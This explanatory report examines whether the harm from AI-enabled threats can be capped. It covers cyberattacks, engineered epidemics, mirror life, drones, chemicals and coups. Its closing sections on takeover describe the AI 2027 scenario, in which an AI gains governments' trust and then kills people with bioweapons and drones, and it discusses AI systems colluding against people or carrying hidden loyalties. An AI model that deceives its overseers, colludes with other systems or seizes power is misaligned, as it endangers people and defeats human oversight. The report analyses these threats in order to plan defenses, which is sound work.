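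Faster attacks leave people less time to react and limit the losses. During NotPetya, companies that heard about the attack switched off their computers before it reached them. Henderson and colleagues suggest that reactions like this may keep real losses below what a power law predicts. But some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to contain AI attacks automatically while keeping human approval for payments. Automatic containment caps losses because it cuts off an infected machine after the attacker has got in. But it requires software that can disconnect or disable computers across a whole company, such as CrowdStrike's. If thousands of companies buy the same product, a bad update or a successful attack on the supplier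 could shut them all down at once. The NCSC's David Chismon has also warned that autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Companies could reduce the danger by letting the software isolate small groups of machines automatically but requiring a person to approve anything larger.

### What backups can't restore

Defenders can best cap the losses they can reverse. Files, programs and most digital services can be restored from a clean copy, so the loss depends mainly on how long recovery takes. Offline backups that staff regularly practice restoring are probably the most dependable cap on these losses, because they work whatever flaw the attacker used. Stolen money can be partly recovered if a bank freezes the transfer in time.

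Backups don't limit the harm from stolen data. The MOVEit attackers mostly copied data without destroying it, so their victims had nothing to restore. About 190 million Americans had information exposed in the Change Healthcare attack, and people can't change their medical history as they would a password. Espionage presents the same problem. US officials think that hackers affiliated with China were probably behind recent breaches at the CIA and the FBI, according to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026), and the agencies can't make a rival forget what it has read. The only way to cap this kind of harm is to keep less data and store it so that one login can't reach all of it.

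Deaths are irreversible too, though cyberattacks have caused few so far. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One patient died, and the hospital trust named a long wait for a test result as a contributing factor. Economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A tail fitted to insurance claims can't be used to estimate how many people a long failure of power, water or hospitals could kill.

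Cyberattacks can destroy equipment that is slow to replace. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, even though the plant's control systems had no connection to the internet. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace, and workers can't switch the power back on by hand if the transformer is gone. In 2017 attackers reached the computers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant safely in an emergency. Plants can guard against this with mechanical parts that software can't override, such as a pressure valve that opens by itself.

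## Can an engineered epidemic be contained after it starts?

By some estimates, epidemics have an even heavier tail than wars, so a reliable cap on their size would prevent most of the expected deaths. But an epidemic keeps growing until something stops it, and every day of delay makes it harder to stop.

### The sizes of past epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured severity by intensity, the share of the world's population an epidemic killed per year, and could calculate it for 182 of the epidemics. The most intense epidemics follow a power law with a tail exponent ζ of 0.71, so epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times rarer.

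The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed 5.7 of every 1,000 people per year. The same rate today would kill about 47 million people a year. Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic at least that intense every 879 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 730 to 1,081 years. (The paper originally gave 400 years, which the researchers corrected in 2023.) The expected wait depends heavily on how often new epidemics start. They started more often in 1918, when the expected wait was 181 years. If environmental change tripled the present rate, the wait would be 292 years. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, the expected wait is 129 years.

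The dataset excludes all epidemics after 1945 and any earlier ones that vaccines or treatments ended, so it shows how severe epidemics become when medicine does little to limit them.

In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb also found a very heavy tail in the death tolls of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They concluded that the largest death tolls follow a power law.

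*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found the evidence for a power-law tail inconclusive. A power law fits the 43 epidemics with at least 33,100 deaths, with a ζ of only 0.34, but a log-normal fits all 72. Corral then drew ten artificial lists of epidemics from that log-normal and applied Cirillo and Taleb's tests to them. The results looked the same as those for the real epidemics, so the tests can't establish that the tail is a power law.

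The list also has large gaps. It contains one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Leaving out everything before 1485 and after 2000 hardly changed the exponent. Corral (2024) later wrote in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that epidemic deaths do seem to have a power-law tail with an exponent below 1.

The dispute makes little difference to the value of a cap. If the world population of 8 billion is the only limit on an epidemic's death toll, Corral's log-normal implies an average of about 14 million deaths. A perfect cap at one million deaths would reduce the average by 98% under the log-normal and by more than 99% under Corral's power law.

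### Natural and deliberate epidemics

Past epidemics may be a poor guide to a deliberate one. A natural outbreak usually begins in one place, often far from an airport, but an attacker can start several at once in busy travel hubs. Attackers can also plan around defenses. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) expects that governments and unusually competent terrorists could get past publicly known vaccines and drugs.

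An engineered pathogen could also be worse than any natural one. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange rejected the common claim that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. Scientists had recently used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses outperformed natural ones. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) go further and suggest that natural diseases are probably a lower bound on how bad engineered ones could be, because evolution searches inefficiently.

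Past natural epidemics don't set a minimum severity for an engineered one. Natural pathogens are known to spread among people, while an engineered one might not spread at all. Researchers could test the new viruses on bacteria in a dish, but an attacker has no comparable way to find out how a disease would move through a city. Engineering probably produces more failures than nature does, along with a small chance of something worse than nature has produced. The record of past epidemics doesn't put an upper limit on that chance.

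### A race against doubling

If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With cases doubling every three days, a three-week delay allows seven doublings, so defenders face 128 times as many cases.

To make an outbreak shrink, responders have to bring the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. If that number starts at R, they have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of the infections that would otherwise happen. That is more than half if R is 2, more than two thirds if R is 3, and over 90% for measles, which has an R of 12 or more.

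Even with R below 1, each active case still starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself. If defenders get R down to 0.5 when there are 1,000 active cases, those chains will total about 2,000 cases. If they start three weeks later and cases double every three days in the meantime, the total will be about 256,000.

The later start may also make it impossible to lower R. Suppose health workers have to find and monitor 20 contacts for each case. A large city might manage to follow the 20,000 contacts of 1,000 cases, but 128,000 cases would have about 2.6 million contacts. Once there are more contacts than health workers can follow, infected contacts go unnoticed and R rises again.

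### What made SARS easier to stop than COVID-19

| Outbreak | Recorded cases | Recorded deaths | When people usually infect others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | about 8,100 | about 770 | well after symptoms begin | contained within nine months |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2013–2016 | about 28,600 | about 11,300 | after symptoms begin | contained after more than two years |
| Ebola, DR Congo, 2026 | 12,550 by 2 December | 6,209 | after symptoms begin | still spreading |
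| COVID-19, from 2019 | more than 700 million | more than 7 million | often before symptoms begin | never contained |

The most important difference between SARS and COVID-19 was how much they spread before symptoms. Suppose health workers perfectly isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear. The only infections left are those that happen earlier. If θ is their share of all infections, R falls to R × θ. For a disease with an R of 3 and a θ of 10%, roughly like SARS, perfect isolation lowers R to 0.3 and the outbreak soon ends. If half of all infections happen before symptoms, as with COVID-19, R falls only to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

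Contact tracing can close this gap by finding people before they feel ill, but only if it reaches them before they infect others. Esvelt expects even the best systems to fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it.

Ebola spreads through body fluids, mostly to people who care for the sick or bury the dead. It spreads slowly enough that governments could respond months late to the West African epidemic and still contain it. At the height of that epidemic, cases doubled every two to four weeks, so a three-week delay roughly doubled the number of cases. If cases had doubled every three days, the same delay would have multiplied them by 128.

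The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the fastest-growing on record and has been harder to stop, even though the disease still spreads only after symptoms appear. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that health workers have followed up 79–84% of known contacts each week, and attributes the shortfall from the 95% target to fighting, displacement, fear and a lack of transport. Scripps News' *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) also cites misinformation and attacks on medical teams. The vaccine that helped to end earlier outbreaks targets a different species of the virus.

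The response has slowed this outbreak but not reversed it. An earlier WHO bulletin reported 6,757 confirmed cases by 7 September, and Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) gives 12,021 by 24 November. New cases averaged 67 a day over that period and 66 a day over the following eight days. R therefore seems to be close to 1, although the steady count could also mean that laboratories have reached their testing capacity. An outbreak with R near 1 can go on for a very long time, and health agencies say the next phase of the response across Africa will cost $1.58 billion.

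COVID-19 shows that a response can save lives even if it doesn't contain the disease. New Zealand eliminated the virus for long periods in 2020 and 2021, but most countries only slowed it. Marani and colleagues cite modeling in which unchecked spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries.

Researchers disagreed about whether contact tracing was worthwhile once the virus was widespread. Gurley, Lessler and colleagues argued that testing, tracing and isolation had worked for decades and should remain central to the response. Jay Bhattacharya, who now directs the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Mikko Packalen answered that even these defenders conceded that tracing could not control the epidemic. Tracing that lowers R from 1.5 to 1.2 saves many lives but does not cap the harm, because the epidemic's final size is still limited only by the number of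 people left to infect.

### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt's plan assumes that one attacker could release several pandemic viruses at once. In 2022 he knew of no credible examples of viruses likely to cause a new pandemic, but he expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to get the information needed for such an attack. Some of his proposals would delay attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The others are meant to limit an epidemic after a release.

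#### Early detection by sequencing

Hospitals usually test for known diseases. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft, and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. This method can detect a pathogen that no one has identified before, even if no one feels ill. He estimates that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global network tens of millions.

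Sequencing sewage would help most against a disease that spreads for months or years without symptoms, as HIV did. It would gain less time against a fast and severe disease, because hospitals would probably notice unusual patients within weeks. If cases double every three days, a ten-day head start still means a tenth as many cases, but only if officials act on it. In January 2020, 16 days passed between the announcement of a new coronavirus and the lockdown of Wuhan. At that doubling time, cases would grow 40-fold over such a delay. Officials might hesitate even more over a signal in sewage, because it doesn't identify a patient.

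SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, already uses sequencing to look for pathogens in its SecureBio Detection program, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Detecting a pathogen limits harm only through the measures that follow.

#### Protective equipment for essential workers

Esvelt estimates that just over 10% of Americans, or about 35 million people, would have to keep working in person to provide food, water, power, policing, health care and critical goods. If they stayed home out of fear, many people who never caught the disease could die. He proposes giving these workers respirators that blow filtered air into a mask. These respirators protect against airborne pathogens, even unidentified ones.

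The filters are very good but not perfect. In Esvelt's example, someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might breathe in 10,000 infectious particles, and a well-fitted powered respirator would let through between one and six of them. He would add germicidal lights to destroy the rest. Workers also have to remove the equipment safely, and their families may not have any. In 2022 he wrote that nobody had yet developed equipment that was affordable, comfortable and reliable enough. Simpler reusable respirators already exist, but governments would have to buy and distribute them before an attack.

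Protecting workers who make up 10% of the population would do little to stop the epidemic itself. If they mixed with others as much as everyone else did, R would fall from 3 to about 2.7. Their protective equipment would limit the damage from a collapse of basic services, which could be most of the damage if the disease is very deadly.

#### Cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light

Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps can lower R without anyone having to recognize an outbreak or change their behavior. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a wavelength that kills microbes but barely penetrates skin. Esvelt reports that these lamps appear harmless and, when mounted on ceilings, can remove more than 90% of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds. He also expects employers to have a reason to install them, because common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per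 worker.

Killing microbes in a room won't prevent every infection, because people also infect each other at home and at close range. If the lamps stop 90% of infections wherever they are installed, and half of all infections happen in those places, R falls by 45%, from 3 to 1.65, and the epidemic still grows. To bring R below 1, the lamps would have to cover places that account for more than 74% of infections, which would probably have to include many homes. Few buildings have the lamps so far, and the lamps can produce ozone, so wide use needs more evidence about their safety and their effect on infections.

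#### Rapid vaccines

In 2020 scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genome, but testing and manufacturing took most of a year. Governments have since set a goal of 100 days, which Esvelt considers too slow. The omicron variant infected a quarter of Americans and up to half of Europeans within 100 days of first being sequenced, and a virus released in several airports would spread faster. He also would not rely on getting a vaccine at all, because four decades of work have not produced one against HIV.

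Whether 100 days is too slow depends on R in the meantime. If each round of infections takes five days, 100 days allows 20 rounds, and the number of new cases per round is multiplied by R^20.

| R while waiting for a vaccine | New cases per round after 100 days, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | limited only by the number of people left to infect |
| 1.65 | about 22 million |
| 1.2 | about 38,000 |
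| 0.9 | about 120 |

A vaccine could therefore end an outbreak that other measures had slowed to an R of 1.2, even though it would arrive too late for one at an R of 3. If governments can use several of Esvelt's measures together, no single measure has to contain the disease. That is the strongest argument for his plan, but no country has tried the full combination.

Good defenses might also discourage attackers. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) build a US strategy around this idea in *Deterrence by Resilience*. Esvelt thinks they would deter most governments, but that people who want mass death for its own sake will give up only if they believe every available attack would fail.

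### How much does AI change the risk?

Safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders reduce the number of attacks, not their severity, but how often epidemics start affects how reliable a cap has to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, including by accident. The experts' median answers were:

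| Assumption | Yearly chance | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI progress | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

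An experiment with real laboratory work had less alarming results. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks, and let about half of them use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. The median forecast was 27% of those with AI and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual results were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the internet.

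After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had good reason to change it only slightly. About four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Much stronger models have also appeared since. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

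Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Moulange thinks that AI most helps moderately skilled people, such as doctoral students, because novices fail even with help and the best experts don't need it. Other 2026 evidence suggests that the tools are improving steadily rather than suddenly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) describes early 2026 as a period of refinement for AI models that design proteins and genomes. In its previous review, NTI found that laboratory robots were still uncommon and usually needed a person's help.

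GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates the risk from attackers acting alone. If AI enabled many more science graduates to produce a virus and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The report equates this to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If such epidemics have as heavy a tail as past ones, that average is the least reliable number in the calculation.

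All these estimates are judgments about something that has never happened. In the newer survey, the middle half of the first-round answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters' answers were much closer together after they saw the trial result and each other's estimates, but they could still be wrong.

### Funding in 2026

The US government has asked for far more money for biological defense after cutting some of that funding. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in July 2026 federal agencies proposed spending $53.3 billion over three years on future health emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. The agency that develops vaccines, drugs and tests would get $33.2 billion of the $53.3 billion. Funding for the national stockpile of emergency supplies would nearly triple, from $750 million to $2.1 billion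 a year. Congress would still have to provide the money.

Esvelt criticized an earlier US plan for devoting more than two thirds of its budget to biomedicine. The new proposal gives 62% to that one agency, so it still favors measures that take months to arrive over those that could lower R immediately. The government has been inconsistent even about vaccines. In 2025 it canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type scientists can redesign fastest.

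The US government is also changing its biodefense staffing and research funding. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). It lost much of that expertise early in Trump's second term and is now rebuilding it because of concerns about AI. A planned ten-year agreement would give military biodefense programs access to NIH money for infectious disease research, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. Democrats in Congress call this a diversion of funds, but NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says the work will still serve public health.

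Bhattacharya and his deputy have also argued against the usual approach to preparing for pandemics. In *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that their alternative amounts to ignoring the problem. Respirators and lamps must be ready before an attack begins, and leaders who doubt the value of preparation are unlikely to have them in place.

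### Several releases at once

Starting an outbreak in 12 cities instead of one makes it 12 times as large from the beginning. If cases double every three days, that gives defenders about 11 fewer days to respond. They also have to contain the outbreak in every city, which is the greater problem. If they had an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each city, they would contain all 12 outbreaks only 28% of the time.

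Several releases also make it less likely that every outbreak will die out by chance. An outbreak that starts from one case with an R of 2 dies out by itself half the time, but the chance that 12 such outbreaks all die out is one in 4,096.

Countries usually deal with an outbreak by sending staff and supplies to the place that needs them. In September 2026 a WHO official said the Congolese outbreak alone needed 5,000 more workers. If a dozen countries faced outbreaks at the same time, each would keep its workers and equipment at home.

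An attack with several pathogens would be even worse, because each would need its own test and vaccine, and a patient who recovered from one could still catch another. Respirators and clean air would work against every airborne pathogen, which is the best reason to invest in them even if vaccines become available much faster.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things, including proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made it yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward creating it, estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They warned that one could be extraordinarily dangerous and urged researchers not to create it unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

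Immune systems rely partly on the shapes of a microbe's molecules to recognize it and break it down, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. With enough food, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Biologists base these predictions on what they know about ordinary organisms, and no one can safely test them on a living mirror bacterium.

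Most defenses against an epidemic are designed for diseases that spread from person to person. Isolating patients would do little against an organism that also grew outdoors. Standard sequencing would miss mirror DNA, the mirror image of natural DNA, because it relies on natural enzymes, and ordinary vaccines might not work. Some antibiotics might work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but no one could treat whole forests or farms with them. Filters and ultraviolet light don't depend on whether an organism's molecules are natural or mirrored, so they could still protect people indoors, though not their crops.

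Wiblin suggested in January 2026 that mirror bacteria are so hard to make that AI could meaningfully help only a state program. That leaves time to agree on limits before anyone can make them. In late 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site gave a 64% chance that a major international forum will formally address mirror organisms as a security concern by the end of 2030.

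## Which AI-enabled threats have no reliable cap, and what is proposed for them?

An epidemic has no built-in limit on the harm it can do. Defenders can limit the harm from a bomb, because the blast fades with distance, and from an attack that wipes a company's files, because the company can restore them from an offline copy. AI could also help people attack with drones or chemicals, help a leader seize power, or itself act against human interests, and it is harder to tell whether the harm from these threats can be limited.

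### Three layers of defense

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers that stop most dangers from killing everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover if it does. A cap on severity belongs mainly to the response layer, although people often have to build it in advance.

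They also describe three ways a catastrophe can become global:

- It can be large from the start, like an asteroid strike, so that nobody gets a chance to respond while it is small.
- It can grow enormously in one or two steps through a leverage point, as when a few people with launch authority start a nuclear war. Leverage points are common in systems that people designed to concentrate power or control.
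- It can cascade through many smaller steps, like an epidemic. That gives people more chances to respond, but the early ones count most.

The chance p that a given danger causes human extinction is the product of three chances:

p = c · g · e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery. The chance g corresponds to a cap's leak rate.

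If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, then p is 0.02%. Halving any of the three halves p. Taking five percentage points off c also halves p, but taking five points off g reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore compare layers by how many times defenders can halve each chance, and the next dollar should go where halving is cheapest. A chance close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, almost nothing can keep the damage local once a large asteroid has hit, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food. As the easy improvements in one layer run out, another becomes cheaper to improve, so a large budget should end up divided among all three.

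The rule leaves out interactions between layers, but one event can weaken several defenses at once. In 1977 a small bomb at Gran Canaria's airport killed nobody but diverted many planes to Tenerife. The crowding there forced planes to taxi along the runway, where two jumbo jets collided and 583 people died.

### A test for caps

Five questions follow from this framework:

1. Does the harm copy itself? If not, the attackers' supplies limit it. If so, someone has to stop it faster than it grows.
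2. How much of the harm happens before anyone can respond? Only limits already in place can reduce that part.
3. Can it strike many places at once? If it does, no region can spare help for another.
4. Does it disable the response? A defense that depends on hospitals or networks may fail when people need it.
5. Can people undo the harm? If they can't, even one failure of the cap may be too many.

| Threat | Copies itself | Mostly over before a response | Many places at once | Disables the response | Can be undone | Reliable cap |
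|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and bombs | no | yes | rarely | rarely | no | yes, for each site |
| Drones | no | yes | yes | possibly | no | for each drone, not for each plan |
| Chemicals | no | often | possibly | partly | no | yes, if the quantity is small |
| Cyberattacks | sometimes | often | yes | possibly | files yes, stolen data no | only for what backups can restore |
| Engineered pathogens | yes | no | yes | yes | no | none proven |
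| Mirror life | yes | unknown | eventually | possibly | probably not | none known |
| Seizure of power | no | often | yes | yes | sometimes, after decades | none once it succeeds |
| AI takeover | yes | unknown | yes | yes | probably not | none known |

The entries for mirror life and AI takeover are judgments about things that have never happened.

### Drones and chemicals

A small drone carries at most a few kilograms of explosive, so each one can kill only people close to it. But this doesn't cap the harm from an attack, because an attack can use many drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases as far apart as the Arctic and eastern Siberia. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and Ukraine said each drone had its own pilot. If AI flies the drones, one person could launch hundreds.

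The harm still grows only in proportion to the number of drones. If half of them get through and each of those kills two people, 100 drones kill 100 people, and killing a million people takes a million drones. Investigators would probably notice someone buying and moving that many, but a pathogen could kill as many people without such a stockpile.

Drones weaken some existing caps on harm. Concrete barriers keep trucks away from a building but do nothing against an attack from above, and jamming a radio link doesn't stop a drone that steers itself. Strikes on several crowds in the same hour could also send more wounded people to hospitals than surgeons can treat. Nets, roofs and interceptors can protect particular places, but cities have too many crowds to protect every one.

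A drone could do much more harm by hitting a tank of poisonous gas. In 1984 about 40 tonnes of toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people within days. In 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, released about 60 tons of chlorine and killed nine. The gases were different, but Bhopal also had more people nearby. Operators can therefore cap the harm by storing less of a dangerous chemical and keeping it away from homes. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Washington's main sewage plant replaced its chlorine gas with bleach, which is safer.

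Attackers who make their own poison have to produce it in quantity and spread it well. Aum Shinrikyo built a factory meant to produce tonnes of sarin but never got it into full production. AI advice might solve some of the chemistry, but attackers would still need the ingredients, the equipment and a way to release the gas. Poison can also make responders ill. After Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, about a tenth of the ambulance workers and nearly a quarter of the staff at one hospital reported symptoms. Protective clothing and washing victims outdoors would reduce this risk, so a cap in the thousands of deaths seems fairly dependable for homemade chemicals. For industrial chemicals, the cap depends on what companies store and where.

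### AI-assisted seizure of power

Someone who seizes a government illegally normally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers held back, and lawmakers climbed the fence to get in and voted down the decree within about three hours.

AI could reduce the number of people whose help a plotter needs. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. With ten, it is about 90%. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent, because they watch what others do, but a smaller group still has fewer people who might expose the plot.

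In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later adopts. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

A seizure of power doesn't spread by copying, but its harm is still hard to cap. Control of a few offices can bring control of a whole country, and the plotters' first targets are the courts, the press and the army that could respond. People have sometimes reversed such seizures, as in Portugal, where army officers in 1974 overthrew a dictatorship that had begun with a coup in 1926. That would be harder under a regime with AI-controlled weapons, because fewer officers would be able to change sides.

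Governments can cap the damage from a plot beforehand by dividing power. For example, different companies could supply the AI for different military units, so that a hidden loyalty in one product wouldn't affect every unit. That does little against a head of government who lawfully commands all of them. Guarding against such a leader would also require AI systems that refuse certain orders, under rules that someone other than the leader writes and checks. None of the measures listed here limits the harm once a plot has succeeded.

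### AI systems acting against human interests

An AI system that turned against people would probably be the hardest threat to cap. It could copy itself, work in many places and attack whoever tried to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify it as an "agency risk", meaning that something deliberately tries to reach everyone. An isolated island protects well against a disease, but much less against an opponent that looks for survivors. The system would still need chips and electricity, which people could cut off if they knew where it was running and still controlled those sites.

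The best-developed argument that defenses could limit such a system comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments and fills the land with factories. In 2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

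Buterin accepts the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument. He objects that it gives the attacker almost godlike technology while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He estimates that better air could reduce the spread of disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce spread by a factor of 18, which would lower even measles' R from 12 to about 0.7.

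The multiplication works only if the measures cover nearly everyone. If a tenth of infections happen where none of them apply, R for measles falls only to 1.8, and the disease keeps spreading. But Buterin argues only that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. The AI would then have a reason to wait, and it could use the time to gain more power.

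He names three conditions for success. Consensus-1 must not control every country's police and biological defenses, it must not be able to hack them all at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need defenses. He expects software developers to gain the advantage over hackers eventually, because they can use AI to find flaws before releasing a program. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that checks what they are told.

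Kokotajlo agrees that a messy war is more plausible than a clean massacre, and that defenses could foil any particular attack if a friendly AI of similar strength built them in time. But he expects people to lose the war. An unhackable power grid wouldn't be enough for France, which would also have to defeat robot armies that the United States and China had built.

Much of the disagreement is about who would build the defenses. Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to install the lamps and sensors. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to have absorbed or beaten its rivals by then, and fears that even a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but thinks that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, replies that a six-month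 lead matters less if factories and weapons take years to build.

Current gaps are within the range under debate. In early 2026, the best models that anyone can download lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. That is some evidence against a runaway leader so far. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, a four-month lag could mean a much larger difference in ability.

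Having several AI developers doesn't help if all their systems are untrustworthy. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author, thinks such systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answers that one system could do better by exposing the others, since people can offer it a reward backed by courts and contracts. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or could judge which system was telling the truth.

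Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objects that a system much smarter than people would find a better method of attack than any they could prepare for. His claim can't be tested, but preparing for one imagined attack at a time does have this weakness. Buterin makes a good case that an AI takeover could fail, but he doesn't establish a cap on the harm, because all three of his conditions could fail together if one developer's systems run the police, the networks and the news.

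### Defensive acceleration

In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed building defenses faster than weapons, an approach he called d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. It favors technology that protects people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air-cleaning systems, secure software and hardware that users can check. He compares this to giving sheep armor instead of hunting wolves, and warns that a powerful AI could take over a central system built to hunt down threats.

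Kokotajlo would decide case by case whether to rely on catching attackers or on protecting everyone they might harm. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. Drones call for the same approach, since no city can put a roof over every crowd. Protection is more practical against airborne disease, because the same filters work no matter who made the pathogen.

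Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that anyone will build the defenses in time. He asks why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He adds that governments didn't invest heavily in fast defenses even after COVID-19. This is a serious objection to a plan that depends on wide coverage. A company can profit right away from selling a better AI model, while much of the benefit of clean air in its offices goes to people outside the company. Defensive acceleration would probably need public money or building rules as well as better inventions.

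### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Toner offers a way to decide how quickly defenses have to be ready. She starts from the fact that training the most advanced model gets more expensive over time, but matching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. Preventing terrorists from ever getting a particular capability would therefore require watching more and more people. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because soil contains traces of uranium.

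She proposes that defenders use the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier AI capability appearing and becoming widely available, to secure power grids, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of downloadable models, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defensive work starts before the first model has them.

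For cybersecurity, the buffer before downloadable models catch up with today's best closed models is now about half a year. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared models on an index that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A few months before, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a gap of four to seven months for the previous generation of downloadable models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap is widening again.

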